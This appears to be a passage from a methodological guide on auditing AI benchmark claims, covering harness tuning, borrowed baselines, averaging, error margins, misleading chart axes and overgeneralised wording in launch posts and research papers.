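Producers have a good argument for using their own harness. Customers use a model in a product that its maker has designed around it, so a score from a minimal harness may understate the performance they will get. Epoch AI partly agrees. It considers a standard harness usually sufficient for comparing models, but thinks measuring the best available performance requires leading products such as Claude Code.

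The argument is fairly strong for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The adapter provides general features for managing memory and gives no hints about the games. Its best run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best run in the Standard harness. A programmer who plans to use these features can reasonably rely on the 99.9% result. But Astra may not lead other models by the margin in OpenAI's table, because at least one of them was tested with a different harness.

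The argument fails when customers can't get what the producer tested, as happened with o3. OpenAI also advertises 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, in its opening paragraph on Astra. It ran that test without its production safeguards, and the version it launched refuses to create such attacks. OpenAI discloses both facts further down the post, and the score is useful for judging the model's risks, but it isn't a score for the product customers get. OpenAI's defence of Sol's 11.5% on the newer version of the test has a similar problem. In the footnote, OpenAI appeals to what "real customers" would experience, but Forlini reports that the company was considering a return to 5.5% because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

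A producer can also adjust a harness until it suits one benchmark. Epoch AI warns that customising harnesses for each model makes this more likely. One check is to run the tuned and standard harnesses on tasks the producer did not use during development. If Norvane's harness adds six points on the 200 advertised bugs and none on 200 new ones, customers should not expect that gain.

To claim fairly that "this is what customers will get", the producer should name the product that includes the tested harness and state the effort level, time limits and cost per task. It should also disclose how many settings it tried and whether anyone tuned the harness on the benchmark's own tasks, and give a score from a standard harness next to the tuned one. For Astra, most of this would fit in a sentence: "99.9% in our own harness at high effort, the best of six effort levels, and 62.7% at best in ARC Prize's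 Standard harness."

In its post, OpenAI prints the extra instruction it gave Astra for a programming test called FrontierCode and states that it did not optimise the wording for the test. For OpenAI's internal hallucination test, by contrast, the system card omits even the number of questions, as the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini. Astra's reported score on that test was 4.2% when OpenAI first published the post, 2% a few hours later and 4.2% again the next day.

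Outside testers can help establish how much a tuned harness adds to a score. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, began by reproducing OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's own Codex harness, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. If an outside tester matches a producer's score in the producer's harness but gets a lower one in a standard harness, the difference probably comes from the harness rather than a mistake in the tester's set-up.

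## Comparisons, averages and charts

Readers judge a score by what it is compared with. The producer chooses the rival and which score to report for it, decides how to combine several results into one number, and draws the chart.

### Weak and borrowed baselines

Weak baselines make a new method look better than it is, and they are common in at least one field of research. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve partial differential equations faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty of the papers understated how well the standard methods perform.

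In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven popular papers reporting that reinforcement learning, which trains a language model by rewarding certain answers, improved reasoning. Some of the papers reported improvement even when the rewards were unrelated to correctness. Chandak and colleagues compared the papers' starting scores with scores for the same models before this training, taken from their developer or from standardised outside tests. Most of the papers' starting scores were much too low. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original had in a proper test.

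One of the papers, *Spurious Rewards*, covers Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model for mathematics. The paper reports that the untrained model scored 49% on MATH-500, while an outside evaluation had measured 64.3%. The table subtracts the 15.3-point difference from each reported gain.

| What the training rewarded | Reported gain in points | Gain from a start of 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 13.5 |
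| The model's own most frequent answer | 26.5 | 11.2 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 9.3 |
| The correct answer to a single problem | 24.4 | 9.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 | 6.1 |
| Any answer in the required format | 16.4 | 1.1 |

In the last row, rewarding the model only for using the right format raised its score by about as much as the gap between the two starting scores. This supports Chandak and colleagues' suspicion that the training had largely taught models to answer in a form the grader could read. Better prompts and settings can get models to do that without any training.

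A commenter on the forum version of Chandak and colleagues' *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM* reasonably objected that a better test set-up might add 15 points to the trained model too, which would leave the reported gains intact. Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should ideally retest all the models in one set-up, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained models were not public. The commenter concluded that the papers contained too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were false, which is the most that a comparison of published figures can show.

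Testing both models in both set-ups would show how much of the 21-point gain is real. The model trained with random rewards scored about 70% in the original set-up. If it scores 85% in the better one, where the untrained model scores 64%, the whole gain is real. If it still scores 70%, about 15 of the 21 points came from the untrained model's low score in the original set-up.

Companies often copy a rival's score instead of running the rival's model themselves. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) lists the scores OpenAI reported for several companies' models alongside Anthropic's scores for its own models. The benchmark has 89 command-line tasks. Terminal-Bench also runs a leaderboard, which lists some of the same models in more than one harness. These sources allow four comparisons between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

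| Where the two scores come from | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's figures for both | 88.0% | 83.4% | +4.6 |
| Each company's figure for its own model | 88.0% | 84.3% | +3.7 |
| Leaderboard, each model in its own company's harness | 83.4% | 83.1% | +0.3 |
| Leaderboard, both models in the same harness | 78.2% | 80.4% | −2.2 |

OpenAI's figure for its rival is close to the leaderboard's, but its figure for its own model is 4.6 points higher than the leaderboard's. The same is true of its comparison with Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI gave Opus 78.9%, exactly the leaderboard's score for that model in Claude Code, so it may have copied the figure. Taking GPT-5.5's score from the leaderboard as well would have cut its lead over Opus from 9.1 points to 4.5. All these scores may be correct, but a producer shouldn't compare its own best set-up with a rival's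 ordinary one.

Independent scores for the same model can also differ. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* covers a harder version with 66 tasks. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 59% on it in one of its indices and 56% in the other, which tests the model inside Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. A competitor could quote the lower figure and truthfully call it independent. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40% and 37%, so Astra led by 19 points both times, which shows that a lead measured within one set-up can be more stable than the scores themselves.

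A borrowed score also has to come from the same version of the test. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, the benchmark's makers removed eight of the 74 tasks in version 3.0 and revised another 20. Artificial Analysis also switched to a different harness when it adopted version 4.0, according to a copy of its announcement in the newsletter The Code. A rival's score from an older version would therefore be a poor baseline for a new result.

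A comparison can mislead by leaving out a competitor, even if every score in it is correct and current. On AutomationBench-AA, a test of business workflows, Artificial Analysis gives Astra 69%, Grok 4.6 67% and Sol 60%. Artificial Analysis named both competitors, but a report that compared Astra only with Sol would show a lead of nine points instead of two. A company can fairly leave Grok out if it claims only to have improved on its previous model, but not if it claims to lead the field. The auditor should list the strongest systems available on the day of the report and check which are missing.

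Human baselines need the same scrutiny. On GPQA Diamond, experts with PhDs score 65% and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%, according to Artificial Analysis. Whether a model that scores 60% outperforms "humans" therefore depends on which group is the baseline. The number of attempts also matters. If three experts each had an independent 65% chance of answering a question correctly, there would be a 96% chance (1 − 0.35³) that at least one of them was right. A model's best score from several attempts should not be compared with a person's score from a single attempt.

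Many benchmarks have no human baseline. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found a human comparison in 32.4% of them. Where there is one, a reader needs to know how many people took part, who they were, and what time and tools they had. If five people's scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, their average has a standard error of 12/√5, or 5.4 points, so a model's three-point lead over that average is not clear evidence that it outperforms people.

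### What an average hides

Suppose Norvane sells Tern as a customer-service assistant and tests it on 900 questions in English and 100 in Spanish, beside its rival Plover.

| | English (900) | Spanish (100) | Average over all questions | Average of the two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tern | 94% | 60% | 90.6% | 77% |
| Plover | 90% | 88% | 89.8% | 89% |

Norvane can truthfully report that Tern scores higher than Plover on average, 90.6% to 89.8%. But those averages weight English nine times as heavily as Spanish, and readers can't see from them that Tern fails four in ten Spanish-speaking customers. If both languages count equally, Plover leads by 12 points.

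The right weighting depends on the buyer's mix of customers. Tern is four points better in English and 28 points worse in Spanish, so the two are level when the Spanish share s is 12.5%, the solution to 4(1 − s) = 28s. A company with a smaller share of Spanish-speaking customers would get more correct answers from Tern, and one with a larger share would get more from Plover. Even if Tern scores higher on average for a company, the company may decide that 60% is too low for any group of customers. To reweight a report, a buyer needs the score and number of tasks for each group, which take up little space.

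Tests given equal weight in an average can still have unequal influence on the result. Artificial Analysis gives Astra 62 and Sol 55 on its Coding Agent Index, and both scores are consistent with an equally weighted average of three tests.

| Test | Astra | Sol | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 56% | 37% | +19 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 62% | 54% | +8 |
| DeepSWE | 68% | 72% | −4 |

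Terminal-Bench alone contributes 19/3, or 6.3, of Astra's lead of about seven points. A test moves an average much more when models' scores on it are far apart than when they are close together. Artificial Analysis also reports that the older model did better on DeepSWE, but readers who see only the two index scores would miss this.

An auditor can test how much the ranking depends on the weights by finding which weights would reverse it. If DeepSWE has weight w and the other two tests share the rest equally, Astra's lead is 13.5(1 − w) − 4w. This reaches zero at w = 0.77, so Sol would come first only if DeepSWE made up more than 77% of the index. Astra's lead is therefore robust to this kind of reweighting. Tern's lead over Plover, by contrast, disappears when the Spanish share rises from 10% to 12.5%.

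The maker of an index can also change its contents, as Artificial Analysis did in September when it moved its main Intelligence Index to the newer Terminal-Bench and added AutomationBench-AA. A graph of progress should therefore use one version of the index throughout.

### One point or half the errors

A rise in accuracy from 98% to 99% is a gain of one percentage point, and it also halves the errors, from 2% to 1%. "Half the errors" sounds much more impressive, and a producer can choose it for its own model while describing a rival's identical gain as "only one point". "Half the errors" also fits a rise from 50% to 75%, a gain of 25 points.

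Whether the relative or the absolute change describes a result better depends on the use. If a hospital processes 10,000 forms and corrects each mistake by hand, a fall from 200 mistakes to 100 halves that work. If its staff check every form anyway, the gain may hardly matter. Giving the counts before and after lets readers work out both changes.

Error counts also show when a change is too small to trust. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, a score of 98% means ten errors and 99% means five. Suppose the new model fixes five of the old model's errors and makes no new ones. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. The claim "half the errors" would rest on five tasks and miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

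Larger changes can also be described accurately in several ways. Astra's 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is 19 points above Sol's 40%, which can also be reported as 48% more tasks solved or 32% fewer failures. Artificial Analysis writes that Astra "hallucinates half as much" as Sol on its knowledge test. The rate fell from 92% to 51%, a drop of 41 points, or 45%, so "half" slightly overstates the change. A reader who sees only "half" also wouldn't know that the rate is still above 50%.

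### How large a lead has to be

Suppose two models each score about 70% on 500 tasks. If their results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.7 × 0.3/500 + 0.7 × 0.3/500) = 0.029,

or 2.9 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 5.7 points, so a lead of 73% to 69% could easily be due to chance.

The two models normally attempt the same tasks, though, and tend to succeed on the easy ones and fail on the hard ones. A paired comparison takes this into account. It uses only the tasks on which one model succeeds and the other fails, because the rest cannot contribute to the lead. If d is the share of such tasks among n tasks and the two scores are close, the margin is approximately

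1.96 × √(d/n).

| Tasks on which exactly one model succeeds | 95% margin for the difference, in points |
|---|---|
| 210 of 500 (what independence would imply) | 5.7 |
| 100 of 500 | 3.9 |
| 50 of 500 | 2.8 |
| 20 of 500 | 1.8 |

A four-point lead is inconclusive if the models' successes are unrelated, but fairly convincing if the models disagree on only 50 tasks. Calculating the smaller margins of error requires each model's result on each task, so publishing those results would often help a producer whose model really is better.

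Readers sometimes check whether two models' error bars overlap, which is too strict a test. Each model in this example has a margin of 4.0 points, so the bars overlap until the lead reaches eight points, but a lead of six points is significant even with independent samples.

A lead on a small benchmark must be much larger to be distinguishable from chance. On the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra scored 59% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52%, a difference of about five tasks. With independent single runs, the margin of error for the difference between two models would be 17 points. Astra's 19-point lead over Sol just exceeds that margin, but its seven-point lead over Fable 5.1 is well below it. Repeated runs and a paired comparison could narrow the margin.

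A reported margin of error may cover less uncertainty than readers assume. Terminal-Bench lists the top two entries on its version 2.1 leaderboard at 83.4% ± 2.2 and 83.1% ± 2.0, which are too close to show which is better. Its instructions call for five attempts at each of 89 tasks, or 445 attempts. For the top entry, a 95% margin that allowed for chance in the selection of tasks would be 3.5 points if all tasks were equally hard, and wider otherwise. The reported 2.2 must therefore cover less. It may reflect only the variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks, or it may be a single standard error.

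Few benchmark papers do any of these calculations. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts examined papers from six leading conferences, and only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The Oxford Internet Institute, which led the review, warned in *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) that reported differences between systems could therefore be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the lack of tests does not make every difference noise. For example, on 500 tasks a two-point lead needs a test but a 20-point lead hardly does.

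The 16% figure is approximate. Two reviewers examined a sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement across all the review's questions was 0.52, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewed papers date from 2024 or earlier and introduce new benchmarks, so the figure doesn't describe company launch posts.

### Bars of the wrong height

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025 with a livestream that included a bar chart of scores on SWE-bench Verified. The bar for GPT-5's 52.8% was taller than the bar for the older o3's 69.1%, when it should have been about three quarters as tall. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) points out that the bar for 69.1% was also level with one for 30.8%. On another chart, about deception, a bar for 50.0 was shorter than one for 47.4.

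Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a chart from the GPT-5 launch a "mega chart screwup". He said the chart's numbers were accurate but its bars were wrong, and that another slide had wrong numbers, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch*. Checking the numbers would have caught only the error on the other slide. Altman blamed staff tired from working late, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* reports that he described the blog post and system card as accurate. Tech.co, however, writes that OpenAI corrected the blog post as well.

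His explanation that it was a mistake is plausible. OpenAI's main score for GPT-5 on this benchmark was 74.9%, above o3's 69.1%, so the company had little reason to fake the height of a bar. But viewers who looked only at the bars got the wrong impression, whatever the cause.

A few days later, the EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on AI evaluation, published a critique on Hugging Face that placed the episode in a wider pattern. *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* (2025) lists missing error bars, truncated axes, selective reporting and missing context as common faults. It attributes them to charts having to serve as both marketing and technical evidence, under great time pressure. It also mentions criticism of Anthropic for announcing Claude Opus 4.1 without error bars. That model's score of 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified has a margin of error of about 3.8 points.

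### Cut and logarithmic axes

An axis that starts above zero exaggerates leads, as in Norvane's chart of Tern and Plover. If the axis starts at c, a bar for score a is (a − c)/(b − c) times as tall as a bar for score b. On an axis that starts at 83%, the bar for the leaderboard's 83.4% would be four times as tall as the bar for its 83.1%, although the 0.3-point lead is probably due to chance.

A small note under a chart is a weak remedy for an axis that doesn't start at zero, because knowing about the problem doesn't fully protect readers. In five experiments that Yang and colleagues published in 2021, people judged differences between bars to be larger when the axis did not start at zero, and the effect persisted after the researchers taught them about it. In 2020, Correll and colleagues found that visible signs of a cut, such as a broken axis, did not remove the effect either.

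A full axis can understate a difference. Bars for 98% and 99% accuracy look nearly the same on a scale from 0 to 100, although the first model makes twice as many errors. Charting the error rates instead, as bars of 2% and 1%, shows this on an axis that still starts at zero. The auditor can redraw a chart both ways, with margins of error added, and check whether readers would still accept the producer's claim.

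Logarithmic axes are common for costs, computing power and time, which can vary a thousandfold. Equal distances on these axes represent equal ratios, so $1 is as far from $10 as $10 is from $100. Suppose an agent scores 40% at a cost of $1 per task, 50% at $10 and 60% at $100. Its results form a straight line on a logarithmic cost axis, which looks like steady progress. On an ordinary axis the line flattens sharply, because the first ten-point gain adds $9 to the cost of each task and the second adds $90.

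The choice between a logarithmic and an ordinary axis can change which cost gap looks larger. Artificial Analysis measured Astra's cost per task at $0.82 at low effort and $3.26 at maximum effort, and Fable 5.1's at $7.63. On a logarithmic axis, the gap between Astra's two settings is 1.6 times as wide as the gap between Astra at maximum effort and Fable 5.1. On an ordinary axis, the second gap is 1.8 times as wide as the first. A buyer with a fixed budget per task needs the dollar amounts, while someone who wants to know how many times cheaper Astra is can use the logarithmic chart.

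Bars on a logarithmic axis are misleading because the axis has no zero, so their relative heights depend on where the designer starts the axis. Two of METR's estimates of Sol's time horizon were 11.3 and 71 hours, a ratio of 6.3. If the axis starts at one hour, the bar for 71 hours is 1.8 times as tall as the other. If the axis starts at ten hours, it is 16 times as tall. Replacing the bars with dots avoids this problem because readers judge dots by their position on the scale.

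## From a score to a conclusion in words

A chart can be accurate while the sentence above it claims more than the test measured. Suppose Norvane found that Tern repaired 64% of 200 bugs at the first attempt. "Tern is an expert programmer" would present that test result as a general ability. "AI can now repair software" would extend the result from one model to a whole technology, and "Tern will clear your backlog" would extend it from test conditions to a customer's own work. "Teams that use Tern release fewer bugs" may be true, but readers could take it to mean that Tern caused the difference, when the sentence reports only an association.

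Spin is wording that makes results look more favourable or more conclusive than the evidence allows. Wording can also make a result look worse than the evidence allows. A critic of the industry could describe the same test as "AI fails at more than a third of software repairs".

### The evidence a claim needs

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what the producer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Whether they match depends partly on whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic. A construct is an abstract quality, such as intelligence, that testers have to infer from things they can measure. In the guide's example, good arithmetic may support the claim that a model can be used as a calculator, but it is poor evidence that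 the model is intelligent.

The guide warns that people often use GPQA to support inflated claims about reasoning, and it also quotes Anthropic's claim that Claude shows "graduate-level reasoning capabilities". Suppose a company makes that claim about a model that scored 85% on GPQA Diamond. The table starts with the narrowest claim the company could make and shows what each broader claim would need.

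| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "It answered 85% of these 198 questions correctly" | A correct count and the test settings |
| "It can answer graduate-level science questions" | Similar scores on new questions, with enough of them in each science |
| "It reasons about science at graduate level" | Sound working on open questions, where it cannot recall the answer or pick it from a list |
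| "It reasons at graduate level" | Results in law, history and other subjects, beside those of graduates |
| "It can do a graduate researcher's work" | Trials on real research projects, including the time people spend correcting it |

The score alone supports only the narrowest claim. According to Baack and colleagues, 47% of GPQA Diamond is chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology. The biology score therefore comes from about 20 questions and has a margin of error of about 16 points. The benchmark's makers also chose questions that are hard to answer with a web search, but Baack and colleagues object that a question can be hard to look up because the information is scarce rather than because it takes much reasoning.

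Some generalising is reasonable, because models that do well on one broad measure usually do well on others. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared 53 models' scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and on Chatbot Arena, which relies on visitors' votes. The correlation was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. A company with good results on a range of benchmarks can therefore fairly say that its new model is more capable than its last one. But a correlation between models can't support a claim such as "graduate-level", which compares a model with people.

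Evidence from practice is much scarcer than evidence from tests. Gringras and Salahshoor cite Chen and colleagues' review of 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine, which found only 19 prospective randomised trials. A model can answer medical questions very well without improving anyone's treatment, for example because doctors ignore its advice or already know the answer.

Even data from real workplaces can mislead if users chose the product themselves. Suppose Norvane finds that programmers who use Tern repair 20 bugs a week and those who don't repair 14. It could truthfully write that Tern's users repair 43% more bugs. But suppose experienced programmers repair 22 bugs a week and beginners 12, with or without Tern, and that 80% of Tern's users are experienced, compared with 20% of the others. The averages are then

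0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 12 = 20 and 0.2 × 22 + 0.8 × 12 = 14,

and Tern has made no difference to anyone. To find out whether it helps, Norvane would have to give it to a random half of the programmers.

### One benchmark under several names

Developers sometimes indicate which ability a benchmark tests only by the heading they list it under. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, and its makers say it evaluates "code capabilities". But Baack and colleagues report that only 53.7% of the 2025 releases that highlighted it presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and DeepSeek and Z.ai also under skills for agents. xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Alibaba's labels included "post-training" and "text".

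Some of these labels are more misleading than others. "Text" and "post-training" organise a results table and hardly describe an ability. "Reasoning" is defensible, since programming problems require it, but a reader may take it to include legal or medical reasoning, which LiveCodeBench doesn't test. A model that is good only at programming could then seem to have two strengths, one under "coding" and one under "reasoning". The remaining 46.3% therefore measures inconsistent labelling, only part of which is spin.

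An auditor can check a label against the benchmark's own documentation and the producer's earlier posts. If the label changed between two releases, the auditor should ask why, especially if the new one is broader. If the model's score on the other tests under the old label has fallen, the change may have hidden a decline.

Benchmark makers can also describe their tests too broadly. Baack and colleagues examined five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning and concluded that they mostly cover science, technology, engineering and mathematics. That is true of GPQA Diamond and of Humanity's Last Exam, which is 41% mathematics. It fits MMLU less well, because these subjects make up a third of its questions. By the researchers' own count, science, technology and engineering account for 42% across the tests. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam also acknowledged that a high score would not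 by itself suggest that a model can do research autonomously.

### Spin in studies of cancer prediction

Medical researchers have studied spin for longer than AI researchers have, and have begun to look for it in machine learning papers. *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies that used machine learning to predict outcomes such as a cancer patient's survival. The researchers searched two medical databases for papers published between 1 January and 5 September 2019, screened 2,922 and included 62.

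No established method existed for identifying spin in such studies, so they adapted schemes from other kinds of medical research. Two reviewers independently extracted the data from each paper, and a third settled disagreements where necessary. They checked seven things:

- whether the authors followed a suitable reporting guideline
- whether a protocol (a plan of the study) was available
- whether strong words such as "novel", "excellent" or "optimal" had enough support
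- whether the figures had squashed or cut axes
- whether comparisons between models were fair
- whether the methods, results and conclusions agreed
- whether the abstract agreed with the main text

The reviewers read each statement in full and compared it with the study's aims, sample size, methods and results before deciding whether it was spin. They did not count a statement as spin just because it contained a strong word.

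| Finding | Studies (of 62) |
|---|---|
| No protocol available | 62 (100%) |
| Strong or leading words without adequate support | 35 (56%) |
| Results inconsistent with the methods section | 15 (24%) |
| Recommended clinical use as the next step | 11 (18%) |
| Abstract inconsistent with the main text | 7 (11%) |
| Figures with squashed axes | 3 (5%) |

The review contains a small mismatch of the kind the reviewers were looking for. Its abstract gives the rate of results inconsistent with the methods as 27%, but its text and table both report 15 of 62, which is 24%.

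The comparisons between models are more worrying than the adjectives. Of the 36 studies that developed several models, 32 compared them in the discussion, but none of these had stated the comparison as an aim or calculated how many patients it would require. Thirty-two studies, including some of the same ones, compared their models with previously published ones, and 19 of these reported that their own were better. Only one study had tested an earlier model on its own patients. The others used published results as the baseline, as AI companies do when they copy a rival's score.

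Most claims of superiority also relied on a single kind of measure. In 25 of the 32 studies that compared their own models, that measure was the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it would stay the same if the model added ten percentage points to every patient's risk, even though a patient with a 5% risk would then be told 15%. Of the 11 studies that recommended clinical use, only three had checked whether predicted risks matched actual ones, and none had examined whether the predictions would lead to better decisions.

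Dhiman and colleagues cautiously call their findings "highly suggestive of spin", and the 56% calls for similar caution. It covers one field over eight months, with no comparison group of studies that used older methods. A single unsupported "novel" also counts the same as a claim that a model is ready for patients. Thirteen of the 15 studies with inconsistent results included extra analyses that their methods sections didn't mention, which may be poor record-keeping. The other two left out planned models, which is selective reporting.

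### Coding a report for spin

An auditor can adapt this procedure to a launch post by listing every claim in the headline, opening paragraph and conclusion, and writing beside each the narrowest claim the results support. Beside Norvane's "nearly four in five", for example, the auditor would write that Tern repaired 78% of 200 ready-made test bugs in up to five attempts each. The auditor should also mark claims that are weaker than the results, because a search for words like "superior" will miss claims like "AI fails".

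Two people should code the claims separately, since judgements about wording are partly a matter of taste. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two coders judge 100 claims. Both mark 40 as spin, both mark 45 as fair, and they disagree about 15, so they agree on 85%. In total, one coder marks 50 claims as spin and the other marks 45. Coders who marked claims at random at those rates would agree on 50% of them (0.50 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.55). Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

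Gringras and Salahshoor each coded whether the conclusion in a paper's abstract was about the tested model or about language models in general. On the 177 papers that both had included, kappa was 0.76, just above the minimum of 0.75 they had set in advance. Coders can apply such a category fairly consistently, but a difference of a few percentage points between two companies' rates of spin could still come from inconsistent coding. The coders should calculate kappa before they discuss their disagreements, and publish the rate each of them found.

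### When "AI" means one older model

Gringras and Salahshoor applied their coding to a much larger collection of papers. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and found 112,303 papers published from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model" or "ChatGPT". They then used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts and select 18,574 papers that tested a named model on practical tasks and reported a numerical result. Many were about medicine, and others covered law, programming, education or scientific reasoning.

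The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, their definitions and the results that would count against the hypotheses. Some of these tests were easy to pass. For example, their claim that abstracts generalise too much would have failed only if fewer than 5% of abstracts did so.

To measure how far the tested models lagged behind, they used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. A paper's gap is the score of the best model available at the time of the test minus the score of the best model in the paper. The median gap was 10.45 points across 12,668 papers. By comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap grew by about 4.1 points with each later year of publication.

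Some gap was to be expected, because hardly any paper can test a model better than the best one available. The study acknowledges this and relies on the size of the gap, which depends heavily on when each test took place. Only 18.4% of the papers with accessible full text gave a test date. For the others, the study assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later.

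A paper published on 1 December 2025, for instance, would usually get an assumed test date of 4 June. GPT-5 came out in August, so it would not count as available. The true gap would be larger if the researchers had actually run their test in September, and probably smaller if they had run it in January.

| Assumption about the test date | Median gap in points |
|---|---|
| Day of publication | 14.84 |
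| 180 days before publication (preregistered) | 10.45 |
| 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model | 3.52 |

In the first three rows, the authors used the stated date where a paper gave one. The gap is positive and growing under every assumption, but the headline figure is about three times as large as the figure from known dates. The papers with known dates may not be typical. About 28% of medical papers gave a date, compared with 5% of programming papers, and researchers who record their dates may also choose newer models. Applying the 180-day rule to the 746 papers with known dates would show how much of the difference comes from the rule.

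A related figure is even more fragile. Among papers that tested a model when a stronger one from the same family was available, the median gap was 12.63 points. The comparisons were limited to stronger models released within 90 days of the tested one, and 64% of them paired GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, whose listed dates are exactly 90 days apart. With OpenAI's own date for GPT-4, the two releases are 91 days apart and those pairs no longer qualify. Changing only that date reduces the median to 8.54 points.

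The finding about wording doesn't depend on test dates. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) state their conclusion about "AI" or language models as a class. DeepSeek flagged only about 42% of abstracts as general, but it missed many cases. In recent papers, it flagged 76% of the abstracts that human coders considered general and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. If the true share is T, DeepSeek should flag a share of 0.76T + 0.05(1 − T). Setting this equal to 0.42 gives T = 0.52, close to the 52.5% from Gringras and Salahshoor's more elaborate correction.

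One human coder's labels alone would have given 50.2% and the other's 58.6%, so "about half" is a safer summary than 52.5%. The odds that an abstract generalises also rose by 23% per publication year, enough to raise a share from 45% to about 50% in one year. Some of these generalisations are justified. A paper that tested ten leading models has better grounds for a conclusion about language models than a paper that tested one, but the coding doesn't distinguish between them.

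Even the methods section often doesn't tell readers what the researchers tested. Of the papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 2.2% stated in the abstract whether it was on, and 21.2% stated it in the full text. The second figure is fairer because abstracts are short, but it is still low. Only 5.6% of full texts on models that can use tools mentioned whether the models had any. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied.

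These omissions often make AI look weaker than it is. The authors describe a hypothetical paper that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without tools or web search, and concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who reads that in 2026 may conclude that no current system can help. An accurate conclusion would name GPT-4o mini and add "without tools or web search". To illustrate how such limits might combine, the authors reduce a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified to 9.9% through nine downgrades. The 9.9% is not a measurement, and only three of the downgrades come from direct comparisons, each of which also switches to an older model.

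The study's hypothesis was that papers with negative conclusions had tested models further behind the best available, but the data did not support this. The gap in negative papers was 0.29 points smaller than in positive ones, with an interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. So the study doesn't show that old models explain the literature's negative findings.

It also does not show that those findings are false, because the best current model might fail at the same diagnosis. "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth," the authors write. They audit the claims in an abstract and leave it to replication to determine whether the conclusion would hold for a newer model with better settings. Their title uses the phrase "capability misrepresentation", but a footnote explains that they don't accuse individual researchers of bad faith.

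The audit also departed from its plan. The two coders' agreement on each paper's main model was 0.68, below the required 0.80, and the audit continued when the plan required it to stop. The authors later applied a mechanical rule instead and found that other choices of main model would put the median gap between 10.45 and 14.01 points. A language model directed by one of the coders settled disagreements that should have gone to an independent third reviewer. The search probably found only about 60% of the relevant papers in the two subject areas the authors checked. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also found a widening lag in medical research, but they measured the models' age, not their ability, so their result supports the trend but does not confirm its size.

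### What wording does to readers

Spin matters if it changes what readers believe. In the SPIIN trial, published in 2014, Boutron and colleagues randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read an abstract either with its original spin or rewritten without it. Each abstract reported a cancer trial whose main result was not statistically significant. Clinicians who read the spun version rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10.

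A later trial found no such effect. Shinohara and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*, randomly assigned 622 Japanese primary care physicians to abstracts with or without an overstated conclusion. The two groups' ratings of benefit differed by only 0.07 points, which could easily be chance. Both versions clearly reported the main outcome, which may have protected readers, although this trial also differed from the earlier one in its participants and abstracts. For a launch post, this suggests printing the score and its conditions beside the claim rather than in a footnote.

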